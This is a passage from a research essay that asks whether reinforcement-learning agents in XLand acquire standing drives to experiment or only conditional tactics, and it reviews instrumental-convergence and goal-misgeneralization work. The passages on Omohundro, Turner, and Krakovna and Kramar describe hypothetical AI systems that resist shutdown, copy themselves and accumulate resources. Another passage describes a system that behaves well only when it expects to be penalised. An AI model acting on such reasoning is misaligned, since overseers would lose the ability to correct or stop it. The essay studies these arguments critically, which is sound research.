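Fang and Rajan then looked inside the network. While reading the record, it worked out partial results and stored them alongside the memories, and it looked them up when it had to choose a move. Much of the learning from an experiment may therefore happen when the result comes in, before the agent needs it. This differs from both textbook methods, which are to learn a value for each position step by step or to build a model of the maze and plan in it.

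These findings cover only how the model used information. A fixed program chose where to explore, so the model never had to decide whether an experiment was worth running. AdA also uses a transformer for memory, but it learned from reward and chose its own experiments. Nobody has shown that it stores partial results in the same way.

### What small worlds leave untested

In a bandit, each experiment is a choice from a short list of arms and takes one step. An XLand agent has to find out what counts as an experiment, carry an object across the arena and recognise the result. AdA's failure to push objects with a spacer shows how this can go wrong. An XLand agent that doesn't test may have judged the test not worthwhile or, unlike a bandit agent, may never have learned that the test was possible.

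The results also apply better to AdA than to the 2021 agent. A bandit agent learns from the rewards it sees over repeated trials, but the 2021 agent had no repeated trials and couldn't see its reward. Wu and colleagues' theory allows for such agents, because it lets an agent learn from feedback other than reward.

The curriculum is another difference between the small worlds and XLand. In the small worlds, the training tasks came from a fixed distribution, so the agent's beliefs could match the real odds. AdA's curriculum favoured tasks on which the agent seemed to have most to gain, and these may not be typical of XLand. Suppose the untested object is good in 60% of the tasks that the curriculum selects but in only 40% of tasks overall. An agent trained on the selected tasks would test the object even with a single trial, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and would lose 0.1 on average each time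 it did so on ordinary tasks. This would look like a standing drive, although the agent would be acting sensibly on the wrong odds. As in the purple-cube task, a visible rule would distinguish the two explanations.

The two-object task could be built in XLand 2.0. An object that meets the goal would be far enough away that fetching it takes half the trial. Near the start, combining two other objects would produce the same goal object in 40% of tasks and make both vanish in the rest. A one-way drop would stop the player from trying both routes in one trial. AdA's inputs include the number of trials left, so if it follows the Bayes-adaptive rule, it should take the distant object when there is one trial and test the nearby pair when there are two or more. Counting its first choices in each case would show directly whether AdA's testing depends on how useful the test is, which the comparison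 with the single-trial control could not.

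## From useful tactic to standing drive: the arguments

Reward can teach an agent to test objects when a test is worth doing, which makes testing a tactic. The argument for a general drive starts from the observation that some means help with many goals. For example, we can guess that money would help with someone's plans without knowing what the plans are. If experimenting and making tools are like money in this respect, capable agents might come to do both whatever their goals are. That would not be enough to establish a standing drive, because an agent can use something in nearly every task and still leave it alone when it is useless.

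### Means that suit most goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's opening example is a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he writes, it will resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot need not value survival for its own sake to resist shutdown, because it can't play chess once it is switched off.

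Omohundro's argument concerns goal-seeking systems that can improve themselves, and it assumes that they will come to act roughly like the rational agents of economics. The drives include self-improvement, self-protection, protecting one's goals, and acquiring resources. They do not include experimenting on the outside world, although a system that models its own operation does seek information about itself. The closest item is creativity, which Omohundro (2007) lists in an earlier paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, alongside efficiency, self-preservation and resource acquisition.

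A drive in Omohundro's sense need not be a standing drive. His chess robot resists shutdown because being shut down would interfere with its chess, so its resistance could be a conditional tactic. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) objects to the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He notes that filing a tax return helps people with many different goals, but nobody would say that a typical person has a drive to do it.

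Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom assumes an agent that is good at working out how to achieve its goals, and expects the thesis to predict behaviour better as agents become more intelligent, because they will recognise more of their reasons for acting. The thesis is therefore a weaker guide to XLand agents, which may not reason about how to achieve their goals at all.

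Bostrom's list has five items: survival, keeping one's goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Better cognition and technology are the closest to experimenting and tool-making, though neither is very close to leaning a slab against a ledge. Bostrom also says that the reason to keep a goal applies only to final goals, and that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. On this view, a competent agent switches options when the facts change, and switching without new information would be a mistake.

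### Counting goals at two doors

Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors. The first leads to a single end state, and the second leads to a hall where the agent can choose among three others. Each end state has a different reward. There are 24 ways of assigning the four rewards to the four end states, and in six of them the highest reward is behind the first door. The second door is therefore best in the other 18, or three quarters. The probability that the second door is best is also three quarters if all four rewards are drawn independently from one distribution.

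Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, generalise this kind of counting. They keep the world fixed, shuffle the rewards among its states and ask for how many of the shuffled versions an action is optimal. Their main results concern worlds in which one choice opens up a copy of everything that another choice offers, and perhaps more. At least half of the shuffled versions then favour the choice with more options. They also define a state's power as

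POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect, and γ is the discount factor. E averages over the possible reward functions, and the multiplier in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the four rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the hall has a POWER of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three draws. The end state behind the first door has a POWER of 1/2.

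Turner and colleagues' theorems assume a finite world that the agent observes fully, and an agent that acts optimally. They cover keeping options open and, for agents that maximise average reward over the long run, avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents tend to accumulate resources. They mention curiosity once, as a goal rather than a means, when they note that staying alive in an Atari game helps an agent both to finish the game and to satisfy a reward for curiosity.

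The theorems don't extend easily to experimenting, because an optimal agent in a fully observed world has nothing to find out. Counting the agent's beliefs as part of the state, as the Bayes-adaptive formulation does, doesn't easily solve this. The proof relies on permuting rewards freely among states, but the expected reward under a belief is fixed by the rewards in the tasks the agent thinks possible, so it can't be freely permuted.

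A general preference for keeping options open could even make an agent reluctant to experiment. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies in a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because breaking it removes options. Many experiments in XLand 2.0 can remove options in the same way. An agent that brings the wrong two objects together may lose both, along with the chance to reach any goal that needed either one.

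Propping a slab against a ledge fits the counting argument better, since it adds an upper floor to the places the agent can reach. A ramp would be useful to an agent that had to prepare before it learned its target, but the agent in the 2021 case study already knew its target.

More options do not always make a choice better, either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a longer treatment of the same theory, contains a counterexample. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The same proportions could arise in a building where a nearby door opens onto two rooms and a staircase leads the long way round to those two rooms and a third. The staircase offers more choice, but if time matters, only an agent that wants the third room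 should take it.

### When the agent knows its goal

An XLand agent can read its goal, so when it sees the object it needs behind the first door, a general preference for the second door can only do harm. Suppose the object is equally likely to be in any of the four places, one behind the first door and three behind the second. An agent that simply goes to the object will take the second door in 75% of games, and an observer who recorded only the doors might conclude that it preferred the second one. The observer could correct this mistake by looking at the games with the object behind the first door, where the agent would always take the first door.

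A later theorem, from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), covers agents that don't act optimally, but it can't distinguish the two kinds of agent. It requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable. A procedure is retargetable if, for any setting (such as a list of rewards) that makes it choose the smaller set of outcomes, shuffling that setting gives several distinct settings that make it choose the larger set. At the two doors, three such shuffles each swap the best reward with one from the hall, so at least three times as many settings lead to the second door as to the first.

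Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a Pac-Man game with three possible endings: death by a nearby ghost, a cherry or an apple. If the three are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is best in two of the six orders. Agents that choose an ending at random also meet the condition. So does an agent that picks death only when a parameter from 1 to 6 is 1, but not a "stubborn" agent that always picks death.

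An agent that chooses according to its goal takes the second door in 18 of the 24 settings, while one that always takes it out of habit does so in all 24. Both meet the three-to-one requirement, so the theorem holds equally for a conditional tactic and a standing drive. The theorem's "tendency" describes a pattern across goals, whereas a standing drive concerns what one agent does when its goal calls for something else.

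Uncertainty can justify a general preference. Suppose the agent can't see into any room until it has gone through a door, and that from the hall it can see all three rooms before it picks one. The second door then leads to success 75% of the time, against 25% for the first, so the agent should always take it. A window that shows where the object is should remove this preference, but a poor clue shouldn't. If a sign that is right 70% of the time points to the first door, the second is still the better choice, because its weight is 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.225 and the first door's is 0.7 × 1/4 = 0.175. The agent should follow such a sign only if it is right more than 75% of the time, so ignoring a less reliable one isn't evidence of a drive.

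The preference for more options also makes sense only if the agent will know more by the time it has to choose among them. If the three rooms off the hall stay closed and the agent may open only one, each room has a 25% chance of containing the object and the two doors are equally good.

Limited computation can produce a real standing drive. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that compares all four gets 0.8 on average, and one that always takes the second door and then picks the best of three gets 0.75. If comparing all four takes time or effort worth more than 0.05, the habit of taking the second door is the better policy. An agent with this habit takes the second door even in the quarter of cases where the first is best, losing 0.2 on average each time. A small network might settle on such a habit because it lacks the capacity to do better. AdA's tendency to go for black cubes,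 or to the left, could be a shortcut of this kind. If so, the tendency should weaken in a larger network, or when training penalizes the mistake more heavily.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only the goals that fit an agent's training, because a trained agent's goal isn't drawn at random from all possible goals. A goal fits if the agent's behaviour was the best possible for that goal in every situation it met in training. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level both fit. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

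Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state that gives its reward once, while carrying on leads to states the agent can keep revisiting. If a goal that fits the training makes shutdown the better choice, the reward for shutdown must be higher than the reward for any state the agent could revisit often enough. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of these states lets the agent collect the higher reward repeatedly, so carrying on becomes better. The agent encountered neither state in training, so the altered goal fits the training as well as the original did.

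With n such places there are n different swaps, and at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. That is at least three quarters for three places, the same as with the two doors, and at least 99% for 99 places. A place qualifies if the discounted number of visits to it exceeds one. At the first XLand agent's usual discount of 0.99 per step, a place where an agent can stay put would qualify if the agent could reach it within about 460 steps.

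The proof assumes that the agent has learned a goal, that training picked this goal at random from those compatible with training, that rewards are never negative, and that later reward counts for nearly as much as earlier reward. It also assumes that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions as targets for future work. The assumption of a random pick is hard to apply to XLand, where the goal changes with every game and the agent receives it as an input formula. If the agent has learned to satisfy whatever formula it receives, the formula still defines success in an unfamiliar arena, so much less about the goal is random.

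| Argument | What it assumes | What it covers | Experimenting or tool-making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic drives | A self-improving system that acts roughly as economics prescribes | Self-improvement, self-protection, stable goals, resources | Only self-study, and "creativity" in the 2007 list |
| Instrumental convergence | An agent that is good at finding means to its ends | Survival, stable goals, cognition, technology, resources | Yes, in broad terms |
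| Optimal policies | Optimal action in a finite, fully visible world | Open options and avoiding shutdown; resources as a conjecture | Not experimenting; tools only if they open options |
| Retargetable decisions | Choices that change when the targets are shuffled | Ending up in the larger set of outcomes | Only where it leads to more outcomes |
| Trained agents | A random goal that fits the training, and a new situation cut off from it | Avoiding shutdown | No |

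### How a means could become an end

All of these arguments show that an agent has reasons to use a means. An agent with a standing drive would pursue the means even without those reasons, so something in training has to make the pursuit independent of them.

Learned proxies could turn a useful tactic into a standing drive. A proxy is something that correlated with reward in training and that the agent ends up pursuing instead of what the designers rewarded, as the CoinRun agent pursued the end of the level. Training strengthens whatever led to reward, and the algorithm doesn't distinguish means from ends within a successful attempt. If testing objects preceded reward in most games, the agent might come to pursue testing for its own sake.

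Training on many tasks seems to make a useful tactic more likely to become a standing drive. Suppose a million games are spread evenly over 10,000 goals, and testing objects helps in 80% of them. Each goal comes up in 100 games, while testing helps in 800,000. One would expect the network to learn the shared behaviour sooner and more firmly than anything specific to one goal. But XLand's goals are built from the same few relations, and reading the goal formula helps in all million games. By the same reasoning, the agent should learn to follow its stated goal more firmly than it learns to test.

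*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the related argument that many goals give an agent an incentive to seek power and that training would reinforce such goals. The argument assumes an AI system of roughly human-level generality that predicts what its supervisors would penalise. The system behaves well when it expects misbehaviour to be penalised, so it earns high reward, and training strengthens the misaligned goals that made it seek reward.

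XLand agents have no supervisors to anticipate, so they can't take this route, and the paper's three claims there are about power, not curiosity or tools. One part of the reasoning still applies. Reward acts on behaviour, so it can strengthen a motive that made no difference to what the agent did in training. For example, if every game has something to find out, reward can strengthen a liking for testing even though the agent would have tested without it.

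One objection is that people may seek power because evolution often selected for power-seeking directly, a history AI systems don't share. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) replies that the argument rests on power being useful, not on the human case, and that some proposed ways of training AI resemble evolution anyway. It takes more seriously a stronger version of the objection, that designers may find it fairly easy to train a system not to seek power if they try, which evolution never did.

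The objection would apply differently to experimenting in the two XLand agents. Self reward-play in the first two generations of the 2021 agent was close to direct selection for experimenting. AdA had no such training, so any drive it has to experiment would have to come from testing that was useful at the time.

### The toolbox view and the diversity view

Some early readers of the 2021 results thought the agent had learned several strategies and the conditions for using each one, with no common motive behind them. Even moving things around until something works requires the agent to pick suitable objects, do it only when it has no better option, and stop as soon as it succeeds. The best evidence for this view comes from AdA, which tried various objects when it had seen no demonstration and went straight to the right rule when it had seen one.

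The toolbox view explains the behaviour without supposing that the agent values information, but its conditions are easy to adjust after the fact. If an agent throws slabs when throwing can't help, a defender of the view can always say that the condition was "being stuck" and the agent was stuck. The view yields a firm prediction only if someone states the condition before the test.

A related view is that, as a first approximation, a trained agent copes with changes in a feature only if that feature varied in training. An agent that only ever has to reach yellow pyramids can specialise in yellow, but if the colour varies, it has to learn something that works for any colour. On this view, an XLand agent would have learned general strategies for one class of games, and it should fail at a goal that the XLand goal language can't express, such as "move all the pyramids near each other".

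Stooke and colleagues report that the first XLand agent fell into chasms it couldn't escape. They suggest that agents assume they can't get trapped, since no training world had such places.

The diversity view also predicts which behaviours will turn into drives, if the usefulness of a behaviour is treated as the feature. If testing always helps in training, the network has no reason to learn when it doesn't, and should test regardless. If games with readable rules and games with hidden rules are both common, it should learn when testing helps. The 2021 agent probably had little practice at leaving objects alone, so it is the more likely of the two to have a habit of disturbing them. This prediction depends on the mix of training tasks and doesn't require any claim about means that suit most goals.

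### Valuable to have, rational to pursue

Philosophers have challenged an earlier step in the convergence argument. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates. The first is that resources, technology and the like would be valuable for an agent to have, and the second is that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him with his aims, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for better technology, and stopping to develop it would delay the delivery.

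Thorstad makes the same division in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that many later statements of the thesis establish only the claim about value, then assume or argue that the claim about pursuit follows. In XLand, the first claim can hold without the second. Knowing which pair of objects makes the purple cube would help an agent in any hidden-rule game that needs the cube, but the agent may lose the sphere and the rest of the trial by finding out.

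Gallow then examines the claim about pursuit directly. He represents an agent's desires by a number for each way the world could turn out, and he supposes that the numbers are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts a bias appears towards those that leave less to chance. If the desires are normally distributed, the spread of an act's expected value is proportional to

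‖P‖ = √(Σ P(W)²),

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to outcome W. A certain outcome gives 1, and two equally likely outcomes give about 0.71. Expected values that vary more are more often the highest of the three, and also more often the lowest.

If an agent chooses between two acts with certain outcomes and one experiment with two equally likely outcomes, and no two options share an outcome, the experiment is best about 30% of the time and each of the other acts about 35%. So one-off choices are slightly biased against experimenting.

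A defender of convergence can reply that the thesis is about putting oneself in a better position for later choices, which one-off choices leave out. In the example of the two doors, the second door has a three-to-one advantage only because the agent chooses again in the hall. If chance decided which of its three rooms the agent entered, the two doors would be equally likely to be better. Gallow partly agrees. He finds that agents with random desires lean towards acts that give them more choices later and towards preserving their desires, but he finds no such lean towards survival, better cognition, technology or resources.

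The assumption of random desires fits XLand poorly. Gallow's agent may care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself, whereas an XLand goal refers only to relations among objects, players and floors. Routes to the same arrangement therefore differ in value only by how long they take. This brings XLand closer to the worlds that Turner and colleagues study, although its designers chose the relations rather than drawing them at random.

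*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the convergence thesis contains some truth but may not predict much, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The thesis should predict best for agents that have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An XLand agent that turns a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube gains an object that some goals require and loses two that other goals require, so whether it has more power afterwards depends on which goals one counts.

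*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines the more basic question of what it means for an act to promote a goal. It argues that neither of two existing accounts, one based on probability and one on fit, can support the alarming form of the instrumental convergence thesis. The same difficulty arises in the two-object task with a single trial, where whether testing the unknown object "promotes" the goal depends on the alternative it is compared with. Testing has an expected reward of 0.4, which is higher than standing still (0) but lower than using the known object (0.5).

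Critics have also questioned individual items on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, although goal preservation is the only item that Gallow's analysis supports. This dispute has little bearing on XLand, where agents get a new goal with each game.

### Where the predictions differ

Three kinds of agent would behave alike in ordinary training games. The first works out what would help it reach its goal, as Bostrom's argument supposes. The second has acquired a drive to experiment, and the third applies stored strategies when it meets familiar conditions. Their behavior would differ in games where the cues that used to accompany useful experiments appear but experimenting doesn't help, or where experimenting helps but those cues are absent.

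| Situation | Reasons about means | Has a drive to experiment | Has a toolbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing helps, and the signs are familiar | Tests | Tests | Tests |
| Testing helps, but the signs are unfamiliar | Tests, in a new way if necessary | Tests in the ways it knows | Doesn't test |
| Testing is useless, but the signs are familiar | Doesn't test | Tests | Tests |
| Testing is useless, and the signs are unfamiliar | Doesn't test | Tests | Doesn't test |

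AdA's failure on "Spacer tool", where it never learned to push objects with a third one, belongs in the second row. The failure is evidence against the view that AdA reasons freely about means. It doesn't distinguish between the other two views, because an agent with a drive to test wouldn't necessarily find a new way of testing.

The test in the last row can distinguish a single drive to experiment from a collection of separate habits, and it can measure the drive's size. The agent gets one trial in an unfamiliar scene with two objects, one with a 40% chance of giving a reward of 1 and the other with a known reward. It is shown the probability and the known reward in a form that it demonstrably uses in other tasks. An agent that cares only about reward should test the uncertain object when the known reward is below 0.4 and choose the known one when it is above 0.4. If the agent keeps testing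 until the known reward reaches 0.5, its drive is equivalent to 0.1 of extra reward. Repeating the measurement with different goals would show whether this value stays about the same, as expected from a single drive, or varies widely, which would suggest separate habits.

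## Whether learned tactics persist when conditions change

An agent with a drive to experiment and an agent with a set of strategies to choose from behave differently only in games unlike the ones they trained on. In such a game, a learned behaviour can transfer, fail or persist harmfully. It transfers if the agent still uses it and benefits from it. It fails if the agent doesn't use it where it would help, or can no longer carry it out. It persists harmfully if the agent carries it out as skilfully as before even though it now reduces reward. Only harmful persistence is evidence of a standing drive, and even then the agent may not have noticed the change.

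### A new goal in the middle of a game

In training, the 2021 agent's goal never changed during a game. To see what would happen if it did, Stooke and colleagues took 500 games from their test set in which each goal was a single relation. They made the co-players stand still and lengthened each game by half, to 1,350 steps. The agent pursued one goal for the first 450 steps, which were unscored, then received a different goal and was scored on the remaining 900. In a comparison run, they also wiped the agent's memory when the goal changed, as if a new game were starting.

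The two sets of scores were almost the same. An agent that pursued its old goal for another 90 steps could have lost up to a tenth of the available points, so any such delay in switching must have been brief or rare. The agents therefore still acted on their current goal in a situation that never came up in training.

The network's design may account for much of this. Its recurrent part, which holds the memory, processes what the agent sees and feels but never receives the goal. The goal enters afterwards, in the goal-attention module. The memory can therefore record what the agent saw itself doing, but not the goal it was pursuing. Stooke and colleagues say this arrangement is arguably why the agent adjusts so easily.

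The test can't detect habits that aren't tied to a particular goal. Both runs used the same weights, so an agent that throws objects whenever it is stuck would do so with or without its memory. The agent with its memory intact had spent 450 steps in the arena and could have learned the layout, but it did no better than the agent that had to look around again. Either the agent has little to search for when goals are this simple, or it learns little about an arena beyond what its current goal requires.

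### Drops with no way back

In the two hand-written gap tasks, the XLand agents needed to build a ramp across a chasm to reach an object, but they fell in and couldn't get out. Stooke and colleagues took the falls to mean that agents assume they can't get trapped. In training, a player could jump down from a high floor to a lower one beside it and always find a way back, so stepping off an edge was often a shortcut and at worst a detour. The falls could be explained without that assumption, though, because an agent that simply steps off any edge between itself and its target would fall in too.

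An agent that can't bridge the gap earns nothing at the edge either, so by falling in it loses only the chance to build a ramp. The result is better evidence about whether the agent learned to keep its options open, a tendency Turner and colleagues derive for optimal agents. If the XLand agent had learned this tendency in general, it should have been wary of a hole with no visible way out. It wasn't, probably because no drop in training ever took an option away.

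Another pair of tasks may show a second habit. The agent scored at least once on "Find Cube", where it must find a cube in a complicated arena, but never on "Find Cube With Teaser", where it can see the cube but can't go straight to it. Heading for a visible target works in most arenas, but here it may have repeatedly led the agent to a spot from which it couldn't continue. This explanation is uncertain because the agent did score on "Navigation With Teaser", where the target is a floor instead of a cube. Hiding the cube behind a screen in the same arena would test the explanation. If the agent then does better, seeing the cube was hindering it.

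### Experimenting with another player

The agent never scored on six of the hand-written tasks, and three of those require it to move another player. In "Make Follow Easy", the agent has to get its co-player onto a floor of a particular colour. The co-player follows the agent, so the agent only has to walk there. "Make Follow Hard" has a smaller and higher target floor. In "Sheep Herder", the agent has to bring the other player close to certain objects.

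The agent can't see the co-player's goal. Stooke and colleagues say that it could succeed only by experimenting with the co-player's behaviour, "which our agent does not do". It could also have succeeded by wandering onto the target floor by chance, but its score of zero shows that it didn't. They say in their introduction that the agent seeks out other players to gather information about them, whatever the goal. It seems to look at other players without testing how they respond.

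Training had given the agent little reason to learn this. In the generated test tasks, putting the opponent on a certain floor was usually impossible, and the training filter rejected any task on which the agent did no better than random play. XLand's goal language also has no relation for two players being near each other, so no co-player in training can have had exactly the follower's goal, although one whose goal was to keep the agent in sight might have followed it.

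If the agent had a drive to test whatever it didn't understand, the co-player would have been an obvious thing to test. Its failure fits the toolbox view, since the signs were unfamiliar, but it also fits a narrower drive to handle objects, which would not have extended to players.

### Thirty minutes of further training

Stooke and colleagues also trained the finished agent further on some of the hand-written tasks. Each run lasted 100 million steps, about 30 minutes on their hardware, and used neither population-based training nor the task filter. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch for the same number of steps.

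| Agent | Average score, as a share of 900 points |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 9% |
| Finished agent, no further training | 39% |
| Finished agent, 100 million more steps | 77% |

The gap to the best possible score is smaller than it appears in the table, because even a perfect player needs time to reach its target. The selected tasks were also harder than usual for the agent, which averaged 585 points, or 65%, across all 42 hand-written tasks. Stooke and colleagues report an average improvement of 340%, although the overall score only about doubled. They probably averaged the percentage gains on individual tasks, and a task where the agent started near zero can raise that average a lot.

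"Make Follow Easy" was among these tasks, and after the extra training the agent consistently led its co-player to the target floor. But it played the task with the same follower in about 111,000 games, so it could have learned only that this player follows, rather than how to experiment with co-players. Replacing the follower with a player that runs away would test which it learned. An agent that had learned to experiment would soon start herding the new player from behind, instead of walking to the target floor alone as if the player would follow.

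Nobody measured whether the agent still experimented after the extra training. An agent that practises a single task has less and less to find out, so if experimenting is a conditional tactic, it should disappear from that task. It is harder to predict whether it would also disappear from other tasks. One could put the retrained agent back in the room with the three cubes and see whether it still rearranges them. If it does, the behaviour has survived 100 million steps in which it probably brought no reward. That would be a mild test, since the fifth generation had already trained for at least 120 billion steps. If it no longer rearranges them, the time it takes to relearn the behaviour would help to show whether the extra training had erased it or only suppressed it.

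### Avoiding conflict over a sphere

Stooke and colleagues suspected that the agent might learn to stay out of other players' way when it had an alternative. In their test game, the agent scores if either the purple or the yellow sphere is on an orange floor, while the other player scores only if the yellow sphere is on a grey floor. The spheres are equally far away, so the only reason to prefer the purple one is that the other player doesn't want it. As in hide and seek, they played all 169 pairings of the 13 saved versions, which had never trained against each other.

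Later versions of the agent chose the purple sphere more and more often, though their reward in this game did not necessarily rise as a result. This is only weak evidence that the agent had acquired a general disposition to avoid conflict and kept it after it stopped being useful.

The agent might have come to prefer purple, just as AdA came to prefer black cubes or the left. The sphere that nobody else wanted was purple in every game, so a growing preference for purple would have produced the same figures. According to the paper's main text, each pairing played in 1,000 different worlds, which would at least average out a preference for one side of the room. But according to the appendix, this game used a single world, with 1,000 games per pairing. If the appendix is right, a preference for one side would also look like conflict avoidance. Having the other player want the purple sphere in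 half of the games would remove both doubts.

Avoiding conflict can be useful even if an agent's score stays flat. Suppose that taking the uncontested sphere always earns 700 points, whereas fighting for the contested one earns 700 against a weak opponent but only 400 against a strong one. As opponents improve, an agent that learns to avoid them keeps earning 700, so its score stays flat because the tactic works. Stooke and colleagues report a similar pattern: early versions of the agent, which don't avoid conflict, earn progressively less against later opponents, while the latest version maintains its score against a copy of itself. The early versions are also weaker players in general, which may contribute to their falling scores.

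The game can't measure how strong the tendency is either, since the agent loses nothing by avoiding conflict when the spheres are equally far away. A better test would put the uncontested sphere, say, 50 steps farther away and make the other player stand still. The agent would then lose about 50 points by avoiding conflict and gain nothing. It should switch to the nearer sphere if avoidance is a conditional tactic, but keep going to the farther one if avoidance is a standing drive. Varying the distance would show how many points the agent gives up before it stops avoiding conflict.

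Another probe game, modelled on the game Chicken, suggests that the agent treats other players differently depending on who they are. Each player has one cooperative option, which requires the opponent to see a yellow pyramid, and two dominating options, which require the player to see the pyramid while the opponent doesn't. Against a copy of itself, the agent cooperated more as training went on. Against very early versions, it dominated more. This looks like a conditional tactic, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperating may be harder with a less capable partner. But the game's rules could produce the same pattern without any choice by the agent. If a clumsy opponent never looks at the pyramid, the agent can score only by dominating. The agent also gives up no points by cooperating, because every option earns one point per step. The "2" for a dominating player in the payoff table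 is the number of options open to it, not a higher reward.

### More keys than chests

No XLand experiment made a useful subgoal useless and then counted how often the agent still pursued it. Two experiments outside XLand come close. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used a maze game called Keys and Chests. The agent picks up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. Each opened chest earns a reward, but keys earn none.

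Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, for example, every key opens a chest, so an agent that picks up every key it can find does as well as one that first checks whether it needs another. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, the last three keys are useless, and each detour to fetch one delays a reward.

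In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the small pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which show the keys it already holds, leaving chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe what it learned as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were easier to learn from because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward.

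This is the clearest published case of an agent continuing to pursue an instrumental object after it stops being useful. The agent can still find its way, fetch keys and open chests, so it hasn't lost its skills. Its response to the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen is harder to interpret. Those keys can't open anything, which suggests that the agent responds to how keys look and not to what they do. But the agent seldom held several spare keys in training, so the crowded display may have confused it. The network also has no memory, although it shouldn't need one to compare the keys and chests on the screen.

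Langosco and colleagues don't report how many surplus keys the agent collected. They plot its average reward, which is much lower on the test mazes than on the training mazes, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because the scarcer object limits the reward, and that is keys in one case and chests in the other. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) avoids this problem by using mazes with either three keys and ten chests or ten keys and three chests, so an agent can open at most three chests in any maze. The paper compares the true goal with a proxy goal that also rewards collecting keys. On most mazes with three keys, an agent with the proxy goal would fetch keys somewhat too early but behave much like an agent with the true goal. On most mazes with ten keys, it would make long detours.

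Minimax regret, the remedy in the paper's title, trains the agent to minimise its largest shortfall from the best possible reward. AdA's curriculum, prioritised level replay, follows a related principle, so AdA should be less prone to such habits than the 2021 agent.

Langosco and colleagues also found that a behaviour can continue when the agent's own value estimates no longer support it. In CoinRun, where the agent had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, they made the end wall permeable. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest value to positions at the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Stooke and colleagues inferred the XLand agent's intentions partly from its value estimates, and the CoinRun result shows that such estimates can be a poor guide to what an agent will do. The XLand agent is less exposed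 to this problem because its estimates for each option feed into its policy.

### A partner that leads the wrong way

In the other experiment, from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the agent received direct evidence that its tactic had stopped working. It had to visit several places in an order it didn't know. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and its last reward was one of its inputs. In some training games, a partner program visited the places in the right order but could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone.

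Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested the agent with partners that stayed for the whole game. One moved at random, and another, the anti-expert, visited the places in the worst possible order. The agent kept following them. With the anti-expert, it did far worse than a random policy, even though its input showed the penalty at every wrong visit. The paper that introduced the agent reports that it even repeats a wrong path by itself after the partner has left, and calls this unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training.

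The designers did not reward the agent for following its partner, but they did train it to predict where the partner was, so they directly selected for attention to the partner.

AdA was never tested on a demonstration containing only failures. The misleading partner is close to such a test, and the partner-following agent copied the partner's failures. AdA may behave differently, because it learned in training to use rewards from earlier trials.

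The agent's training gave it no reason to stop following a partner. If every partner in training is right, a Bayesian reasoner would assign zero probability to meeting a misleading one, and no number of penalties could raise it. In a hypothetical training mixture, 1% of partners are misleading, and following a good partner leads to a penalty on 1% of visits, compared with 80% for a misleading one. For an ideal reasoner, a single penalty would raise the probability that the partner is misleading from 1% to about 45%, and a second in a row would raise it to 98%. An agent trained on that mixture should stop following its partner after two bad visits. One misleading partner in a hundred might therefore have been enough to make following a conditional tactic, if the agent could learn from such rare cases.

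The agent may never have learned to use its reward input, which would make its behaviour incompetence rather than a drive to follow. This is testable because some training games had no partner. If the agent finds the right order by trial and error when it is alone but not when the anti-expert is present, it can use the reward, and following overrides it.

### Tool skills after hide and seek

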